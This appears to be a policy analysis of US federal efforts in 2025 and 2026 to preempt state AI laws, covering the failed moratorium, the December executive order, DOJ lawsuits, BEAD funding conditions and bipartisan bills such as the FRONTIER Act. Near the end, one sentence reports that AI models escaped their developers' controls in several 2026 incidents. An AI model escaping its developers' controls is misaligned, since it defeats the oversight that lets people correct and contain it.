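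The phrase "truthful outputs" refers mainly to Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order singles out. Suppose a hiring system gives one racial group lower average scores. The administration argues that a state law requiring the developer to reduce the gap may force the system to give a false result. This argument assumes that the original scores were accurate. State Attorneys General (2026) objected to that assumption in a comment to the FTC, saying that AI models are not inherently unbiased. If the system learned from a company's past discrimination, correcting the scores could make them more accurate.

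### What changed between the draft and the final order

The November draft criticized Colorado's act and California's SB 53, the safety disclosure law for the most advanced models. The signed order does not mention California. The omission probably made little legal difference to SB 53, because the Commerce Department still had to look for disclosure laws that might violate the Constitution.

The more important change was to the legislative recommendation. In the signed version, Sacks and Kratsios may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They may exempt other topics too. The infrastructure exemption does not cover general permitting reforms, so Congress could still override some state rules that slow data center construction.

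These exemptions addressed some of the complaints that had hurt the moratorium. Child safety groups had opposed it from the start, and the House ban had left it unclear whether New Hampshire could limit its own agencies' use of AI. But the exemptions leave out consumer fraud laws and protections for a person's voice, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The order's introduction mentions respect for copyrights, but that would not cover the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's identity rather than a creative work.

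The exemptions also apply only to what the two advisers propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from challenging a child safety law, the Commerce Department from listing one, or an agency from making a grant depend on one. ABC News reported that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but the order contains no such promise.

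### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it does not have this priority, and it alone gives a state court no reason to set aside a state law. Nothing in the text of the December order directly blocks states from enacting or enforcing AI rules, and Colorado could still enforce its laws after the signing. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) nevertheless describes the order as blocking both enactment and enforcement.

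The president can still direct officials to use powers they already have. The Justice Department can ask a court to rule that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. An agency can issue a regulation that preempts state law if Congress has given it authority over the subject. It can also attach conditions to grants, within the limits Congress has set. In each case, the action's legal force comes from the Constitution or a statute.

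That is a serious limitation for AI, because Congress had passed few laws on it. The order directs the task force to argue that state laws "are preempted by existing Federal regulations", but there were hardly any federal AI regulations for state laws to conflict with. The FCC's authority to set disclosure rules for AI models is also doubtful, because its main powers cover communication by wire and radio.

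The order's other main legal argument is that some states unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. A law that discriminates against companies from other states is vulnerable to this argument, but most AI laws apply equally to local companies. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork rules that was based largely on the rules' effects in other states. An AI company that must change its model nationwide to satisfy California would have a similar complaint, which probably wouldn't be enough to win on its own.

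The table compares the December order with the two main versions of the moratorium that Congress considered.

| | House ban | Senate pause, June 25 text | December order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on state AI laws | States can't enforce covered laws | The same, but only in states that receive new BEAD commitments | None |
| Laws affected | Laws regulating AI or automated decision systems, with exceptions | Similar, with different exceptions | Laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy |
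| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Until a president revokes it |
| Federal money used as leverage | None | $500 million in new funds, with a state's existing BEAD grant also at risk | About $21 billion left over from BEAD, plus other grants |
| Use by a company that a state sues | A defense in court | Probably a defense in court | No new defense |
| Who can undo it | Congress, or a court | Congress, or a court | The president, with courts able to block agency actions |

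The most important difference for companies, shown in the fifth row, is that the House ban would have let a company sued by Colorado ask the judge to dismiss the case. The order expressly creates no enforceable rights, so the company would have to keep complying with Colorado's law unless a court blocked the law on other grounds.

The order has one legal advantage over the House ban. It instructs federal officials and doesn't directly command the states, so it avoids the main objection based on *Murphy v. NCAA*. Critics would have to challenge individual agency actions, such as a decision to deny a grant.

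### The leftover broadband money

The BEAD provision is the part of the order most similar to the Senate's moratorium. In June 2025, NTIA told states to favor the cheapest ways of connecting homes, which made their plans less expensive. Roughly $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). States hoped to spend some of it on needs such as digital skills training and cheaper devices.

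The Senate parliamentarian had allowed conditions only on the $500 million in new money, which a state could refuse. The December order targets the existing funds, which total about $21 billion. A state with a listed AI law could protect its share only by changing the law or no longer enforcing it. The threat is narrower in one respect, because the order's mandatory penalty covers only funds for uses other than construction, while the June text had put a state's construction money at risk.

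The parliamentarian's ruling does not bind the president, since the Byrd rule applies only to budget bills in the Senate. But the administration's use of existing money raised a different problem, because Congress controls federal spending and the Supreme Court has required conditions on grants to states to be clear and related to the program's purpose. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, said that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

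Cruz's proposal to amend the BEAD law to add an AI condition supports Matsui's argument, because the amendment would have been unnecessary if the law already contained such a condition. A state could also argue that NTIA was adding a condition to a grant it had already made, since it had committed all the BEAD money a year before the order.

The administration's best answer is that the BEAD law gives NTIA some discretion over other uses of the money. The order cites the parts of the law on state proposals and permitted uses. It also directs NTIA to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. That looks like preparation for a lawsuit, since the explanation would help the government argue that the condition is related to broadband. The connection is hard to see for many AI laws, such as a Colorado rule on hiring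 software, which has little to do with whether a rural county gets fiber.

Even a legally doubtful funding condition could influence a state that needs the money. BEAD decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court, so a state that sued might wait a long time for a ruling and still lose. A governor might prefer to change an AI law that few voters know about.

### Lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

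Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Under her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general or a designee chairs the group, and its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and other senior offices.

The department made its first major move on April 24, when it asked to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had filed against Colorado on April 9 over the state's AI Act (Justice Department, 2026). According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never before directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

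The department argued that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on interstate commerce or federal preemption, the two grounds the order had listed first. The act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems affected groups such as races and sexes, but exempted some uses meant to increase diversity. The department saw this as unequal treatment. Its argument fits Colorado's act well but would be of little use against a law like SB 53, which deals with safety disclosures.

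Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado's legislature soon repealed the provision on algorithmic discrimination and replaced the act. The new version still regulates systems used in important decisions about people. Moriarty writes that it measures bias by existing civil rights laws. This is the closest the administration came to a victory over a state AI law, but it is unclear how much the order contributed, because Colorado's leaders already wanted to change the act when Trump signed the order.

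In August the department took a more limited step in Minnesota, where a new state law prohibits websites and apps from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000 and applies even if the company did not know about the image or intend it. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the department filed a statement on August 18 but took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

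The Minnesota filing shows how little the order's exemptions restrict the department. The exemption for child safety covers only proposals to Congress, so the department could criticize a law against fake nude images, even though such laws protect children as well as adults and have wide support in both parties.

xAI sued first in both cases. ABC News reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no indication that it had gone to court against a state AI law under the order, which is accurate only if joining another party's lawsuit does not count. In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force, which will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

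### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, exactly a year after the Senate removed the moratorium, it published a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026) and asked for comments by July 31. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the agency would take action against AI companies that secretly distort their systems' outputs, for instance to promote an ideology.

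The section on preemption is much weaker. Its only conclusion is the general legal principle that federal law overrides a state law where the two conflict. The agency's announcement used Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Colorado had already repealed the relevant provision.

Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, says a stronger claim would have been difficult because the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law, so the agency has to show a conflict. But a company could have followed both laws by telling customers that it adjusts its system to comply with Colorado's act, since a clearly disclosed practice is not deceptive. The agency could then argue only that Colorado's act obstructed the broader purposes of Congress, a theory that courts have narrowed. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

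The statement could still influence companies. The digital rights group EPIC (2026) objected that the statement discourages companies from obeying state laws by threatening them with federal enforcement. A company might decide it is safer to stop correcting for bias than to risk an FTC investigation. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

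### The missing list and the delayed grants

The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for the list of onerous laws and does not appear to have published one since, so the FCC's deadline never started running. NTIA's notice on AI laws and broadband money was also due March 11. When Matsui asked about it on June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, replied that "no final decision" had been made.

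On September 3, NTIA announced that states could apply for some of the leftover money to connect homes that earlier plans had missed. Roll Call's account of the announcement mentions no condition on AI laws. The order's penalty covers other uses of the money, and NTIA put off the rules for those. A day later, the agency indicated that those rules were not coming soon, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

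The delay weakened the threat because states without AI laws were waiting for their money too. In late September six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, urged Lutnick and Roth to release the rules (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A penalty aimed at California and Colorado may have been delaying Louisiana's money.

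California accepted its BEAD funding in early November but disputed some of the federal conditions. It wanted to keep enforcing state rules on net neutrality and phone companies' duty to serve all customers (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Neither is an AI law. In June, ABC News found no sign that the White House had withheld money from the other grants covered by the order from any state because of its AI laws.

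The order did not noticeably deter state legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors to check whether the developers follow their own safety policies. Many of the new bills were narrower than Colorado's original act, but the order may not be the reason, since governors had vetoed or resisted broad bills before Trump signed it.

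By March 2026, the White House had released its legislative recommendation, a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and to pass federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech.

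## Competing explanations for the two defeats

Participants and analysts blamed the moratorium's failure on the Senate's budget rules, the lack of federal rules to replace the states' own, divisions among Republicans, and rushed drafting. The events of July 2025 lend some support to all four explanations. The December defeat is a harder test, because it came under different Senate rules and after Trump had publicly endorsed preemption. In 2026, lawmakers and the White House also made proposals that dropped some of the features opponents had disliked, and the reactions help show which objections mattered most.

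### What the 99 to 1 vote measures

Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, wrote in November 2025 that it had failed in July because of how its drafters shaped it to fit the budget rules. Taken at face value, the vote suggests that almost no senator wanted a moratorium, but Alvarez did not attribute the defeat to near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. This concession is more credible because opponents stood to gain from presenting the vote as a landslide.

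The events of that night support Alvarez. Senator Ted Cruz had already given up the provision, so voting to keep it could not save it and could only give a future opponent material for a campaign ad. Even the moratorium's public supporters therefore voted to delete it. Cruz had wanted a voice vote, which would have left no count.

Senators' positions before the deal collapsed are a better guide to where the Senate stood. They suggested there were 52 or 53 votes for deletion, including five or six from Republicans. Many of the other Republicans had said little in public, and some may have been lukewarm. The Senate was probably split almost evenly, which would also explain why Republican leaders thought it worth trying again four months later.

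### The budget rules

Alvarez also makes the best case that procedure was to blame. Alvarez argues that Cruz's staff had to distort the moratorium to satisfy the Byrd rule, and that their vague language covered more than Cruz admitted. If so, a moratorium written for an ordinary bill should have been clearer and easier to defend.

The Byrd rule explains why the pause was tied to broadband money, a link that angered local governments and some Republican senators. It also explains why the pause ended up so weak that a state could escape it by refusing a few million dollars. The rule also limited what supporters could offer in return. A federal requirement that AI companies publish safety plans would have had little effect on the budget, so it would probably have failed the same test that threatened the House ban.

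But attorneys general, state legislators and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had objected to the House ban before Cruz added the broadband condition. The Byrd rule also did not require the burden clause, which drew most of the legal criticism in the hours before Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the compromise.

The rule cannot explain the December defeat, because it does not apply to the defense bill. Supporters could write preemption however they liked and still failed to get it into the merged text. A defender of the procedural explanation could point to the 60 votes that the defense bill needed in the Senate. Alvarez had warned on November 19 that a revived moratorium would probably face that threshold. The threshold determined how many Democrats supporters had to win over, but it does not explain why those Democrats refused. Without preemption, the defense bill passed with 77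 votes.

The procedural rules for the two bills did limit supporters' options. Republicans could pass a budget bill on their own, but it had little room for federal AI regulation. A defense bill could include such regulation but needed Democratic votes.

### No federal rules in return

Blackburn stated the substantive objection most clearly when she withdrew from the compromise. Until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." On this view, the moratorium would take away residents' state protections without giving them federal ones. The objection should apply to a moratorium in any bill, and it should weaken once Congress offers real federal rules.

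The lack of federal rules explains both defeats better than the Byrd rule does. It bothered Republican governors and attorneys general in the summer, and some moderate Democrats in the autumn. By then Senator Mike Rounds, who had backed the moratorium in June, also wanted a national standard before Congress blocked state laws.

Lawmakers who said federal rules must come first may not have meant it. Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law, so a senator could set that condition without expecting to have to honor it. A Democrat who did not want to give Trump a victory also had a reason to set it. The evidence from 2025 does not show whether the condition was sincere, because supporters of blocking state laws never published a proposal that met it, though some drafts circulating that autumn reportedly included narrow federal standards.

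### The Republican split

Adam Thierer, who wanted the moratorium to pass, mainly blamed Republican hostility to large technology companies. The July vote count supports an emphasis on the party's divisions, because Republicans could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes if several of them had not joined Democrats in opposing it.

But counting the defectors does not explain why they defected. Blackburn objected to the substance of the trade, so at least one of the decisive Republican votes supports the explanation based on substance as much as the one based on vote counts.

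The split explains less about December, when even a united party would have been seven votes short in the Senate. It still made passage harder, because supporters needed an extra Democrat for every Republican they lost.

Trump's endorsement also did not end the split among Republicans, since Senator Josh Hawley and others stayed opposed. If Republican critics had mainly been waiting for a signal from Trump, more of them should have changed their minds.

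### Haste

A fourth explanation is that supporters moved too fast. Cruz's committee never debated his text, and Alvarez added that Congress never called the state officials who had passed AI laws to testify. Alvarez wanted Congress to deliberate at length before any attempt to limit state laws.

This criticism applies best to the Blackburn-Cruz text, which lasted less than two days. Its exemptions depended partly on the placement of a comma, a problem that a committee hearing might have caught. In the autumn, supporters published no text.

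The House ban, however, had been public for about seven weeks when the Senate removed the moratorium. Opposition grew during that time as governors, legislators and advocacy groups studied the ban. A slower process would probably have hurt that text too, unless its drafters had used the time to change it.

### The March framework and Blackburn's terms

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative framework that Trump had called for in his December order. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists its seven priorities, including protecting children, supporting creators, preventing censorship and preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws. The law firm called the overall approach light-touch. Hawley praised the framework, as one would expect if the lack of federal rules had been a real objection, though praise commits him to much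 less than a vote for a bill would.

Blackburn moved further. In June 2026, Axios reported that she was negotiating with the White House over a package that paired preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, one of her two conditions from July 2025, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect musicians. Her terms had changed little in a year, which suggests she meant them.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

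Representative Jay Obernolte, who had helped draft the House ban, produced the closest thing to a direct test. On June 4 he released a 269-page discussion draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

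The preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* begins with the same words as the House ban but covers much less. It would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what happens before release, such as setting training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could keep general laws, the common law, and laws on how companies distribute AI or people use it.

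Each exception applies independently, so courts would not have to resolve the House ban's ambiguity over "and" and "or". There is also no burden clause. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably have survived intact, because its disputed provision covers distributing voice-cloning tools rather than training them.

In exchange, the draft put federal duties on the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also need a federally licensed outside auditor to check their compliance within a year of enactment and twice a year after that. IAPP traced the audit idea to SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had just passed.

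Violations of the audit rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the audit reports and sue for these penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. This would partly provide the shared enforcement that attorneys general had asked for before the moratorium fight. The preemption clause and the audit requirement would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

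The draft still would have blocked some state rules without putting federal audits in their place. The preemption clause applied to "any artificial intelligence model", but the audits covered only the largest developers. A state could not have set special rules for how a smaller company trained its models, and that company would not have faced federal audits. Even for the largest developers, preemption would have started at enactment, up to a year before the first audit was due.

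According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's AI Transparency Act. The office also said the bill would "federalize" safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those safety laws, but the clause's wording and the sponsor's explanation suggest that it would.

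### Why opponents rejected the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of them had helped release it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's home state also criticized her.

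Some of the criticism repeated the arguments of 2025 without adjusting them to the new text. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". But most such laws concern how companies offer or use AI, which the draft left to the states, and the draft did offer audits in return. Haworth's group also published polls, covered by Gizmodo, in which 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents opposed his efforts "to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, though that wording encourages people to say they are opposed.

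Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, made a stronger argument. He welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft did not clearly meet that test because of its gap for smaller developers.

In 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had been open to discussing a limited override of state laws in exchange for a federal framework. The June draft roughly matched that description, but he called its preemption clause a "generational mistake". Either he was less open to a deal than he had sounded, or the draft's federal rules were too weak. His response to the next version suggests the latter.

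### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The same three Republicans and three Democrats backed it. According to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments, then narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing rules.

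The House ban had also been public for about seven weeks when the Senate removed the moratorium. In 2025 that time mostly brought out more opponents, while the sponsors in 2026 used it to change the text, and some critics changed their minds. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that he had backed the first draft so that it could develop into a better bill, and "that process worked."

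Charlie Bullock, whose analysis had helped opponents of the Blackburn-Cruz text, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned against the moratorium, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. These comments show that some of the moratorium's opponents would consider a bill with preemption in it, but not how common such views were, because both come from a collection of praise that Trahan's office put together.

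Carson also became more positive. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but listed faults in the preemption clause. The preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal auditing system would take years to set up. It might also reach state laws that protect patients and consumers, even though the sponsors meant it to cover only catastrophic risk. It was narrower than in June, but it was now permanent because the three-year limit was gone. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

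These objections are much narrower than those of 2025. For instance, delaying preemption until the audits begin would be a simple change to the text. This suggests that adding federal rules and taking time over the drafting both reduced the opposition, which is consistent with the substance and haste explanations.

They did not produce a law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

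By then, advocacy groups wanted more. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), several groups asked for mandatory safety standards and a federal floor that states could exceed. They argued that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers included Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, whose polls had helped the conservative case against the moratorium. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also signed. It backed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases, but its support for the bill's federal duties evidently did not extend to the preemption clause.

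In October Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

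### The position in December 2026

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act again, and the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, are also major bills on advanced AI and take the same approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three bills, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

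| | House ban, May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws regulating AI or automated decision systems, with exceptions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Laws on catastrophic risk, as the sponsors intended it | No stronger state laws |
| Length of preemption | Ten years | Three years | No end date | Not applicable |
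| Federal duties for AI companies | None | Safety plans and twice-yearly audits for the largest developers | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Independent evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models |
| Sponsors | House Republicans | Three Republicans and three Democrats | The same six | Trahan, without Obernolte |

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws with few or no federal rules in return. The main bills of December 2026 offer federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place. Both approaches have struggled to win support from the other party. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Obernolte has not joined the latest FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. His reasons are not public, but he had wanted uniform national rules since before the House ban, and the new version would not guarantee them.

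The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of why the 2025 attempts failed, because the politics of AI also changed. That summer, AI models escaped their developers' controls in several incidents, which the September letter cited as grounds for stricter rules. Some groups that might have accepted the FRONTIER Act's trade in 2025 may have demanded more in 2026 because the risks looked greater. But Carson criticized the June draft before most of these incidents, so they cannot account for all of the resistance.

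The Republican split also mattered less as the year went on. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and a preemption bill will then need the support of Democratic committee chairs before its sponsors can seek 60 votes in the Senate.
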